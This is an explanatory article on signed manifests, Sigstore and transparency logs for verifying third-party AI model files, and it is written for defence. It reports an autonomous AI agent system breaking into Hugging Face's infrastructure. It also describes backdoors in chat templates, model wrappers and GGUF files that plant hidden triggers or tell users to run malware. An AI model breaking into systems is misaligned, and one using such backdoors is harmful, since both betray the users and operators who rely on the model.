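# Signed manifests and provenance chains for third-party AI models in open registries

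## Model components, open registries and what a signature can prove

An open model registry lets anyone upload parts of an AI model for anyone else to download and build on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest such registry. By July 2026, Hugging Face held about 2.9 million repositories, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A repository is a folder of files with a version history, kept under one account's name, and often that name is all a downloader knows about the uploader.

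A digital signature lets a publisher (the person or organisation that releases the files) attach evidence to the files that does not depend on the registry. A verifier, who may be a person or a program, checks that evidence before using the files. Software distributors have signed their packages for decades, and much of the same technology works for models. Models are harder, though, because they reach the user in several parts that different people may have made, and because nobody can tell how a model will behave simply by reading its files.

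### What contributors upload

A component is any part of a model that somebody publishes separately. The biggest is usually the weights, the numbers produced by training, which take up about 15 GB in a mid-sized language model. The weights come with a configuration file, which describes the model's architecture, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing base model behaves. Hugging Face's documentation page *PEFT checkpoint format* lists the language model BERT at about 420 MB and one kind of adapter for it at about 260 KB. Loading an adapter requires a file of the extra weights, a configuration file and the base model, which the adapter does not contain.

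A model can also include programs. A chat template turns a conversation into the exact text that the model reads, and it runs at every call. Some repositories include Python code that the user must run to load the model, and some weight files can run code too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) lists several common formats that allow this by design, including Python's pickle. Formats that store only data are safer but don't guarantee security, because the same researchers found six previously unknown ways to run arbitrary code through loading features that developers had promoted as secure.

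Finally, people upload converted copies, especially quantized ones, which store the weights at lower precision so the model fits on a smaller machine. Most quantized copies use GGUF, a format that packs weights, tokenizer settings and chat template into one file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

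Changing any one of these parts alone can change what the model does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters that alter behaviour without changing the base weights, and tokenizers that alter how dangerous strings are split into tokens. Fogel and colleagues tested the chat template on eighteen models from seven families, adding a few lines that inserted hidden instructions into the prompt whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. The attack left the weights unchanged, so a user could not have detected it by comparing them with the original.

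### How one upload becomes another's input

Most models in open registries are built from other people's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by further training, quantizing or merging another model's weights; borrowing only the architecture or code does not count. On Hugging Face, the uploader can declare the parent model in a metadata field, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four possible relations: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune.

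Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, and only two of them had descendants. On average, a parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is about twice as long as its child's.

These trees contain only the links that uploaders chose to declare. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier measurement by Horwitz and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of the registry's models had no documented parent.

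Even a declared link between an adapter and its base model may not identify an exact version. An adapter's configuration file holds the name of its base model, but in Hugging Face's example the field for the exact revision is empty. The loading software described in Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* reads that name and automatically downloads whatever is currently published under it, which may not be the same bytes that the adapter's author trained against.

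In the hypothetical example used below, Ana trains an adapter for a public base model and uploads its two files. Ben downloads the base model and Ana's adapter, merges the adapter into the base weights, quantizes the result and publishes it as a single GGUF file under his own account. Chen, who wants a model that runs on a laptop, downloads Ben's file.

Chen never handles Ana's files or the original base, and cannot recover either from what Ben published, because merging permanently blends the two sets of numbers. This arrangement is ordinary. Fogel and colleagues note that the companies that train large models typically release full-precision weights and leave community members to make the quantized files that people actually run.

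### Hash functions and digital signatures

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest is the same length for Ana's small adapter as for Ben's several gigabytes. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a digest that looks unrelated. Two people can therefore check that they hold identical files by comparing 64 characters.

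The shortcut depends on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest. Such pairs must exist, since there are only 2^256 digests and no limit to the number of files, but the difficulty of finding one protects the user. An attacker searching by brute force would need to try about 2^128 files to find any two with the same digest, and about 2^256 to match a particular file that someone else had already published.

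The easier of those two tasks is the one that matters when the publisher is the attacker, because the publisher chooses both files. With a weak hash function, Ben could prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, let a reviewer approve the first and give Chen the second. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same digest under SHA-1, an older hash function that was still widely used.

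A digest alone gives no clue to where a file came from, since anyone can compute one. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the digest printed beside it too. Signatures fill that gap, and they work like this:

1. Ana's computer generates a key pair: a private key, which she keeps secret, and a public key, which she can give to everyone.
2. To sign, she feeds the private key and the digest of her file into a signing algorithm. Out comes a short string, the signature.
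3. A verifier computes the digest afresh from the file on their own disk, then feeds that digest, the signature and Ana's public key into a checking algorithm, which returns yes or no.

The guarantee here is unforgeability. Somebody without the private key cannot feasibly make a signature that passes the check on a message the key has never signed, even after collecting genuine signatures on as many other messages as they like. It needs collision resistance underneath it. Ana signs a digest and not the file itself, so a collision would let an attacker lift her signature off one file and attach it to another without forging anything. (A model usually has several files, so in practice publishers sign a manifest, a list of the files with their digests.)

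Both guarantees concern keys and bytes. A "yes" from the checking algorithm means that somebody or something with access to the private key signed this digest. The mathematics cannot establish whether the signer was Ana or whether the key was ever hers.

### Three questions and three kinds of claim

If Chen's software reports a valid signature on Ben's file, the file contains the same bytes that the signer signed. The signature identifies Ben as the signer only as far as Chen has some reason to connect the public key with Ben. It provides no evidence about what the file will do when it runs.

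*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. Each kind ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

| Kind of claim | What A states about model X | What Chen can check | What Chen must take from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | It has this digest | The digest, by recomputing it | That this is the release A meant to publish |
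| Provenance | It came from process P with inputs I | That A signed the statement; sometimes, by repeating P, that the same bytes result | That A really used P and I |
| Generic property | It has property P, such as a test score | That A signed the statement; sometimes, by running the test again, the score | That the property holds |

The questions and the claims do not match one to one. Integrity claims answer the question about bytes, and property claims address the question about behaviour. The closing words that all three claims share address who signed. Provenance claims add another question, how the bytes were produced, which users easily confuse with who signed them.

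Ben's signature on his file is not evidence that Ana's adapter went into it. Ana's signature does not help either, because it covers two files that Chen does not have. To learn about Ana's part, Chen needs a provenance claim from Ben and has to decide whether to believe it.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's scheme, the consumer first decides whether to trust the signer's identity, then checks the signature, and after that can believe what the claim contains. The last step is justified only if "trust" covers both honesty and competence, because Ben may sincerely sign a test score that he measured badly.

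The coalition concedes that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a signed claim proves false, the coalition's remedy is that consumers trust the signer less from then on. That is still an improvement on an unsigned model card, in which nothing stops a publisher from lying, as Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) observe in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. A publisher can also sign a false claim, but the signature makes the claim much harder to disown.

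### The attackers

How much a signature is worth depends on who the user is up against. Four kinds of attacker matter for model registries.

**An attacker can alter files in transit or at the registry.** Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that a malicious insider, or the registry itself, could easily replace a model. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. It got in through a malicious dataset and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed that its own models were involved.

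Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an attacker accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with public models. To confirm that the models were unchanged without relying on Hugging Face, a user needed a digest or a public key from another source. Signatures are most effective against an attacker who tampers with models at the registry. The Coalition for Secure AI even calls the risk from a malicious distributor "completely eliminated", which holds for users who check the signature and did not get the public key from that distributor.

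In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer identified a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter as malicious. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied the model card almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the page had instructions to run a loading script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

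Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that a repository impersonating OpenAI reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". The impostor did not need to forge a signature or break into an account. If the impostor had signed the files with a new key, the signature would have been valid, and only a user who already knew which key to expect from OpenAI could have noticed that it was the wrong one.

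An attacker might steal keys or accounts. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, any of which might have let a stranger upload files under someone else's name. They add that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models.

If Ana keeps her private signing key away from the registry, someone who steals her account token can replace her files but cannot sign the replacements as her. Someone who steals the key can sign any file as her, and verifiers cannot tell those files from her own.

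**A dishonest publisher** deliberately releases malicious files from a real account, signed with their own key. In November 2026 the security group Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories and reported five malicious ones, from two newly registered accounts. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the best-studied files worked. The attackers appended a Windows program to the end of a GGUF file, after the weights, in a part which model software does not read. They then changed the chat template so that every reply began with a command that would extract and start the program if the user ran it.

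Malspark counted 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and there were 2,807 by the time Hugging Face took the files down two days later. The Hong Kong journalist 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, adds that the first uploads were clean and that the attackers waited for downloads to build up before changing the template on 26 November. If the clean and poisoned versions had been signed with the same key, both would have passed the signature check.

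Ben could do the same. Fogel and colleagues assume an attacker in his position, who takes a legitimate model, edits its template and redistributes it. Their poisoned files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. Ben's page could truthfully credit Ana and the base model. His signature would verify, but it would not show Chen that he had also added a few lines to the template.

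## How a signed manifest is built and checked

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing all of a model's files together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published it in June 2025, along with a free program that makes and checks the signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's core as a signed manifest, which is a list of the model's files with the digest of each, covered by one digital signature.

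Older signing tools mostly work in one of two ways, and neither suits models well. Operating system makers pack everything into one installation image and sign it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that a small change to a configuration file then forces the publisher to sign and redistribute the whole package, which can be tens of gigabytes for a model. Other publishers sign each file separately, which lets a user mix files from different releases without any check failing. Ben could end up with Ana's new weights and her old configuration, each with a genuine signature, although Ana never meant them to run together.

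With a manifest, Ana must still sign again when she edits her configuration, but her users only need to download the file that changed. The manifest also specifies which file versions belong together.

### From a folder of files to a signature

Suppose Ana adds a chat template and a model card to her adapter's weights and configuration, so that her folder holds four files. The signing program then does the following:

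1. It lists every file in the folder by its path, leaving out any that Ana has told it to ignore.
2. It computes a digest of each file, usually with SHA-256.
3. It puts the list into a canonical form, so that the same files always give exactly the same list. Some programs sort capital letters before small ones and others don't, for instance, so the format has to fix the order.
4. It hashes the file digests together into a single root digest, which stands for the whole model.
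5. It writes the result into a structured document called an in-toto statement.
6. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature into one envelope.
7. It saves the envelope as a separate signature file, together with the material a verifier needs to check it.

Ana's manifest might look like this, with invented digests cut down from 64 characters:

```
README.md                   sha256  71c4...e09b
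adapter_config.json         sha256  5c1e...90ab
adapter_model.safetensors   sha256  a47d...13f2
chat_template.jinja         sha256  0be8...7d64

root digest                 sha256  e2f6...4a18
```

If d₁ to d₄ are the four file digests in order, a simple way to compute the root is H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ d₃ ‖ d₄), where H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one digest after another. Changing any file changes its digest and therefore the root. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a root digest mainly so that other signed documents can refer to the model by one short string. But this formula leaves out the file names, so Ana could rename README.md to README.txt and get the same root. The signature therefore has to cover the full list as well.

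In-toto is a framework for recording who did what in a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a "subject", the artifacts it is about, and a "predicate", which holds the signer's claims about them. Descriptions of OMS differ on where the file digests go. The library documentation in CERN's *model-signing 1.1.1* describes the subject as a list of file paths, each paired with a digest. Others have the root digest as the only subject and put the file list in the predicate. One signature covers the whole statement in both layouts, but a program that reads these files shouldn't assume either one.

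According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match subjects purely by digest, and the name is optional. With a layout that makes the four files the subjects, a general in-toto tool could therefore accept Ana's chat template under the name of her configuration file, because the digest is on the list. A verifier written for OMS has to compare the paths as well. In-toto also allows each artifact to have several digests from different hash functions, and counts a match on any one of them. Signer and verifier therefore have to agree on which functions they accept, or an attacker could target the weakest.

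The envelope uses the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) format. It stores the exact bytes of the statement next to the signature over them, so a verifier can check the signature before interpreting the contents. The envelope is wrapped in a bundle format from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The bundle can hold a plain public key, a chain of certificates or, with keyless signing, a short-lived certificate and its entry in a public log.

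Anyone checking a Sigstore signature has to supply the signer's expected identity, because an impostor could sign the manifest and include their own key in the bundle.

The coalition prefers a separate signature file because putting signatures inside model files would mean changing every model format, and new formats keep appearing. It also advises publishers to sign as early as possible, since a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building signing into the training software, so that saving a model also signs it. A second signature at publication still helps by showing which of many saved versions the publisher chose to release.

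### What the verifier finds

When Ben downloads Ana's adapter, his verifier first checks the signature on the statement. If the signature is valid, the verifier reads the signed list, hashes the files on Ben's disk and compares the results with the list.

| Ben's folder | What the comparison finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One byte of the weights differs | The digest of adapter_model.safetensors does not match | Fail |
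| Somebody has added loader.py | A file that is not on the signed list | Fail, unless Ben ignores that path |
| adapter_config.json is missing | A listed path with no file | Fail |
| Ben has only the chat template | One match and three missing files | A check of the folder fails; a check of that one file passes |

In April 2025, Red Hat signed an IBM language model, verified it successfully, then deleted config.json and ran the check again. The program reported "Signature mismatch", which was correct but not very helpful, because the signature itself was intact and the message did not identify the file that had caused the failure.

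A check can also fail when nobody has attacked the model. In *signature verification*, IBM asks users of its Granite models to fetch the large weight files fully before checking, and to make sure they have not added, removed or modified anything. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system that can leave a small placeholder in place of a large file, so the check will fail if a user skips the fetching step.

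The coalition lists partial checking, the last row of the table, as an advantage of separate digests, because a repository often offers the same weights in several formats and most users want only one. It also says that a model's signature is valid only if all the components match. Both can be true, because one is about individual files and the other about the whole model. Ben can confirm that his chat template is the one in Ana's signed release, but that gives him no reason to trust the other files he plans to use with it, such as weights from somewhere else.

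These comparisons don't show whether Ben has the latest release. If Ana fixes a harmful bug and signs a new version, the old files still match the old manifest, and the old signature is still valid. An attacker who controls the download page could keep serving the complete old release, and Ben's verifier would accept it.

Under Sigstore's plan, a registry can verify each upload and show the result on the model's page. The coalition thinks such checks add little for users, who should verify the signature anyway. Some users will still leave the checking to the registry. They are then trusting the registry again, so the signature no longer protects them if someone breaks into the registry.

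### Hashing very large models

Ana's adapter takes almost no time to hash, but a 100 GB model takes much longer. SHA-256 reads a file in small blocks, and each step depends on the result of the one before it, so a second processor can't start halfway through the file.

The manifest solves part of this problem because a computer can hash several files at once, and large models usually come in several files. Red Hat reported in 2025 that Hugging Face recommended splitting weights into pieces of about 20 GB and refused single files over 50 GB. For extremely large models, the coalition suggests also hashing portions of each file separately.

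One way to combine the portions is a Merkle tree. The program hashes each portion, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one digest is left. If one portion changes, the program only needs to redo the hashes that depend on it. The final digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the signer and the verifier have to use the same method and portion size.

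Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large models, in order to check a model every time it loads. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and is about 8.6 GB. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function.

Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate GPU thread, which for GPT2-XL means about a million blocks. The GPU then combines the digests in a Merkle tree. One complication is that the layers of a loaded model lie scattered across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of dealing with this:

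- Copying all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory first, which took another 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL.
- Hashing each layer separately, which was usually slowest but gives a digest for every layer. Those digests would help a user confirm that fine-tuning had changed only certain layers.
- Hashing the layers where they lie, with a table that tells each thread where its block starts. This was fastest in most tests and needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

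The headline speedup of 269 times is for a hash function called SHA3. The gain is smaller for SHA-256, the usual choice in model signing, because modern processors have special instructions that make it fast. For SHA-256, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the main GPU tested and reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

The comparison also somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because the baseline hashed the model as one long stream even though the test machine's processor had 64 cores. A tree hash spread over those cores would probably have narrowed the gap. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and it was tested only on models much smaller than those that take longest to hash.

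*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes an Intel Labs design for those larger sizes. It uses a programming framework that works across different makers' GPUs. The GPU processes a model too big for its memory in chunks and builds a Merkle tree from the results. After fine-tuning, the verifier can reuse the digests of the unchanged parts. This saves the most work when the trainer has frozen most of the model, since ordinary fine-tuning can change nearly every weight.

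They claim that their method cuts the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but their figures for ordinary processors don't quite match. They say SHA-256 takes several minutes on a 100 GB model, but elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. They also give the speed of the connection between main memory and the GPU as 32 GB per second, so just moving 100 GB across it takes about three seconds. A check in seconds is plausible, but the saving may be smaller than they suggest.

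None of this is a good reason for someone like Chen, who has a file of a few gigabytes on a laptop, to skip the check. The overhead matters more to a company that starts many copies of a large model every day.

### What a signature on the weights leaves out

A manifest protects only the files it lists. A signature on the weights alone would have passed every time in Fogel and colleagues' tests of poisoned chat templates.

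Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested a similar weakness in two other kinds of file, wrappers and the settings files they read. A wrapper is a script or template that prepares the prompt and tidies up the model's answer. In their attack, someone takes a harmless model, changes these two files and uploads the package again.

The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two digests. When the wrapper runs, it computes a keyed hash of the marker and an ordinary hash of its own text. If both match the stored digests, it alters the model's answer. Someone who inspects only one of the files is unlikely to see what the two do together. In the main experiments, the wrapper added a visible notice to the answer, an alteration chosen because it was harmless.

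On the five models in the main test, the attack succeeded at rates of 0.91 to 1.00 with no defence. When the defender signed the weights and software packages but left out the wrapper and settings, the rates were still 0.75 to 0.82. Tools that scanned the wrapper, the settings or the model's output did slightly better, with rates of 0.68 to 0.80.

A signature on the weights cannot stop an unsigned script from running, so the drop under partial signing is not a sign of partial protection. The hidden check opened every time its two conditions held, and Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 1.00 to the way programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. Ordinary testing would not have helped much either, since the altered wrapper barely changed scores on most benchmarks. On one sentiment recognition test, accuracy went from 91.3% to 90.8%.

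The attack is limited in practice because the wrapper needs a secret key at run time. The published files do not contain the key, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the model runs. An attacker less concerned with secrecy could leave out the key and put the harmful instruction in the wrapper.

Arif and colleagues conclude that signing and checking the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings, blocks the attack "by construction". A changed wrapper has a different digest, so the check fails before the wrapper runs. But this works only if the user rejects bundles signed with the attacker's own key.

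They also propose a filter that compares the wrapper with a trusted digest each time it runs. To tolerate cosmetic edits, their method removes comments and reduces any run of spaces to a single space before hashing. They admit that a rule that is too loose could let through a change in meaning. This could happen in Python, where indentation decides which lines a condition controls, because the rule would hide some changes to indentation. A manifest avoids the problem by covering the exact bytes, but the check then fails when someone adds a harmless space.

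Even a full manifest can leave out files that the publisher or verifier chose to ignore. IBM's instructions exclude .git and .gitattributes, which hold version-control data rather than parts of the model. An example in Sigstore's documentation excludes README.md as well as Git files. Excluding the README is reasonable because publishers often correct the model card it contains long after they release the weights.

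Leaving README.md out of the manifest also leaves the model card unprotected against anyone who can edit the repository. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 used its page to tell visitors to run a malicious script. If Ana's manifest left out README.md, an attacker with access to her account could add similar instructions to her page without invalidating the signature on her adapter. Including the README and signing again after each edit is safer, and it takes little work because the weights' digest stays the same.

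Ana's manifest can't cover the base model that her adapter needs, because that model is in someone else's repository and her configuration file only gives its name. Ben has to check the base model against its publisher's manifest, or find a signed record that links it to the adapter.

### Loading the bytes that passed the check

A successful check applies only to the files as they were when the verifier read them. If the program that runs the model reads or downloads them again, it may get different contents. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

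Diffusers, Hugging Face's Python library for models that generate images, video and audio, had flaws of this kind until May 2026. One of its settings is supposed to block any Python code in a model's repository unless the user allows it, but researchers at Zafran Security found that a specially made repository could run code anyway. The Hacker News (2026) reports that people downloaded the library more than 8.1 million times in July 2026.

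The Diffusers library fetched a model in two requests. It checked for custom code during the first but loaded the code after the second, so an attacker who could make the two requests return different content could get past the check. Hugging Face fixed this in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

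The Diffusers check concerned permission to run code and did not involve signatures, but a signature check can fail in the same way. Suppose Ben verifies Ana's folder and then starts a program that takes her repository's name and downloads the current files. The verifier worked correctly, but the program may run files that had not been checked. It is safer to download once, verify that copy, and load the model from it with further downloads switched off.

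One of the Diffusers flaws also affected models loaded from a local copy, so downloading the model only once would not have been enough protection. The library's maintainers advised users who could not update to check the folder for unexpected Python files. A full manifest check does this automatically, because it fails if the folder contains any file that is not on the signed list. It would not help if the publisher had put the harmful code on the list.

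A similar gap can appear when the verifier checks one list against another. The documentation for one build of the signing program, on PyPI, the Python package index, describes how to verify a container image without having the model files on disk. A container image packages software with everything it needs to run and includes its own list of digests. The program checks the signature against that list. This saves a large download, but the files that will run have not yet been hashed, so the software that later fetches them has to compare each one with the list.

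The gap can also lie inside one computer. Spoczynski and Melara describe how a verifier might hash the weights on the main processor and then send them to the GPU, which gives an attacker with access to memory a chance to change them in between. They propose hashing on the GPU instead, and eventually protecting the connection with hardware that isolates both chips from the rest of the machine. But the sample loading code in their paper reads the model file once to hash it, then opens it again to load it. An attacker who could replace the file between the two reads would get the altered model loaded, however fast or well protected the hashing was.

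Sentry avoids that second read by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU, so the bytes it checks are the ones the model uses. It can check datasets in a similar way, but the weights are the only part of a model it covers. Other software reads the chat template, the configuration and any loading code, and needs to check them when it does.

For most users, a program that downloads a file again without telling them is a much likelier problem than an attacker with access to GPU memory. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model right after download and again just before loading. OpenSSF adds that anyone who uses a model as the input for another should check it then too. Ben would therefore verify the base model and Ana's adapter immediately before merging them. The merged model has a new digest, so neither of the original manifests can be used to check it.

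## Linking a signing key to a publisher

Even if the signature on Ana's manifest is valid, Ben needs separate evidence that the signing key is hers, because anyone can generate a key pair and publish the public key under the name "Ana".

A publisher can read the digest of her key over the phone to a user who knows her. Strangers on a registry with millions of repositories can't do this, so most users rely on a third party to link keys to names. The registry can vouch for an account, a certificate authority can vouch for a name, or a login provider can vouch for whoever was logged in at the time of signing.

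### Who vouches for the key

The simplest option is to trust the registry's accounts. Hugging Face starts each repository's name with the account name, so the files in openai/privacy-filter come from whoever controls the "openai" account. Users rely on the registry to check the uploader's password or access token.

Hugging Face also lets publishers sign each change to a repository with a long-lived key made by GPG, an older signing program. This adds little if the user gets the matching public key from the same registry, because the registry could replace both the signature and the key.

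A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a name and then signs a certificate tying that name to a public key. Websites prove their identity to browsers this way. A verifier needs only the authority's public key to check certificates for any number of publishers it has never dealt with.

Certificate authorities can make mistakes, and attackers can break into them, as happened to the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how that attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates authorities issue for websites. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. With ordinary certificates, the publisher must also protect a private key for months or years, and verifiers must check whether the authority has revoked the certificate.

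Keyless signing replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one that nobody has to store. The publisher logs in to an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and receives a certificate for a new key that is useful for only a few minutes. A company can also have an automated build workflow sign each release under the workflow's own identity, so that no person has to log in.

### Signing and checking with Sigstore

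Sigstore is the main system for keyless signing, and the OMS program can use it to sign models. It has two central services: Fulcio, a certificate authority, and Rekor, a transparency log (a public record that anyone can inspect and that the operator can only add to). If Ana signs her adapter this way, the following happens:

1. Ana logs in with her Google account. Google gives the signing program a token, a short signed message confirming that this user controls ana@example.org.
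2. The program generates a new key pair and signs Ana's identity with the private key, to prove that it holds that key.
3. It sends the token, the public key and this proof to Fulcio. Fulcio checks them and issues a certificate that ties the public key to ana@example.org. The certificate is typically valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the manifest's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which records them with the time and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
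6. The program discards the private key and saves everything else in a bundle beside the adapter.

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on large open models. Apart from hashing the files, it took about half a second, most of it spent waiting for Rekor. Checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time and needed no internet connection, because the bundle holds all the evidence.

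Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, set out an exact rule for accepting this kind of signature. They designed it for container images, but the same checks work for a model. If d is the digest, σ the signature and C the certificate, the verifier accepts the files only when all four conditions hold:

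- σ is a valid signature on d under the public key in C.
- A trusted authority signed C, and the identity in C is on the verifier's list of allowed signers.
- The proof shows that the entry is in the log.
- t_start ≤ t_log ≤ t_end, where t_log is the time that the log recorded, and the other two are the start and end of the certificate's validity.

The last condition lets Ben verify a signature a year later, even though the certificate was valid for only ten minutes. The log entry shows that Ana's program used the key while the certificate was valid. Somebody who recovered the discarded key the next day could make signatures with it, but the log would record them after the certificate expired, so they would fail this condition.

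In Fotiou and colleagues' test system, entries typically appeared in the public Rekor log about 12 minutes after submission. That is longer than a ten-minute certificate lasts, so the rule can only work if t_log is the time the log accepted the entry rather than the time the entry became public.

The list of allowed signers is the only part of the rule that mentions Ana, so if Ben's verifier accepts any identity, anyone with an email account can meet the other three conditions. Ben should also specify the issuer, the login provider that confirmed the identity. Otherwise an attacker could use a less careful provider that would confirm ana@example.org without checking who controls the address. For a build workflow, the identity is usually the workflow's location in a code repository, and the issuer is the service that ran the workflow.

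Ana no longer has a key to lose, but her signature now depends on Google, Fulcio and Rekor working correctly, and on nobody else getting into her Google account. Signing also puts her email address in a public log from which nobody can delete it.

Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a model registry could act as the login provider, since uploaders already log in to it. This would make signing almost effortless, but the identity in the certificate would then be a registry account again. An attacker who controlled the registry could log in as Ana and sign in her name, although doing so would at least leave an entry in the log.

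Publishers can also use a public log without keyless signing. Sigsum, another signing project, lets them manage their own keys and publicly logs each use. The Notary Project, which mostly serves container images, also has publishers manage their own keys but does not keep a log.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A log would be of little use if its operator could quietly delete or change entries. Rekor guards against this with a Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for hashing large files in portions. Here each portion is one log entry. This is the tree for a log of eight entries, where h3 is the hash of entry 3 and h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together:

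```
                    root
            /                  \
        h1234                  h5678
       /     \                /     \
    h12       h34          h56       h78
   /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
  h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root. Suppose Ana's signature is entry 3. Her bundle contains an inclusion proof, which is the neighbouring hash at each level on the way up: h4, h12 and h5678. Ben's verifier computes h3 from the entry itself, then:

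- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Nobody can feasibly build a proof for a missing entry, because they would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, has 30 levels above the entries. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 30 × 32 = 960 bytes. If Ben had to download every entry's hash instead, he would need about 34 GB.

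An inclusion proof covers the log at one moment. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still starts with all the earlier entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose somebody saved the root when the log had six entries and now sees the root for eight. The operator sends them h1234, h56 and h78, and they check two equations:

- old root = H(h1234 ‖ h56)
- new root = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78))

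The same two hashes, h1234 and h56, cover the first six entries in both roots. If the operator had altered entry 2 between the two roots, h1234 would be different and one of the equations would fail. For a log that has grown to 2^30 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to Ben and the other to Ana. Both would pass every test, because each is consistent with itself. People in different places can catch this by comparing the roots they have received. Fotiou and colleagues assume that enough independent auditors do this, but their design does not cover how to organise the auditing.

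### What a log detects

Ana can run a monitor, a program that regularly searches the log for signatures under her identity. If it finds one she did not make, somebody has either got into her account or obtained a false certificate in her name. Without a log, an attacker could send a forged release to a single victim, and Ana would probably never find out.

The log does not stop the attacker from signing. A forged entry gets the same kind of inclusion proof as a real one, and Ben's verifier will accept it if Ana's identity is on his list. According to Fotiou and colleagues, detection can take as long as the interval between the monitor's checks. If Ana's monitor runs once a day, a forgery could go unnoticed for up to 24 hours, and if nobody monitors her identity, it could go unnoticed forever.

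One proposal is for users to wait to accept a new release until its entry has been in the log for a set time. If Ben waits two days and Ana's monitor runs daily, she has at least a day to warn him about a forgery. But he also waits two days for an urgent security fix. Ana's warning has to reach him outside the log, because the forged entry stays there and its proof stays valid.

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that logging also lets users confirm that they have the same version of a model as everyone else. The inclusion proof in one user's bundle isn't enough to confirm this, because a dishonest publisher could sign two different sets of files as "version 2", log both, and send the second set to one target with a valid proof. But both signatures would be public, so anyone who compared the log entries could discover the deception.

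### Adding the registry's signature

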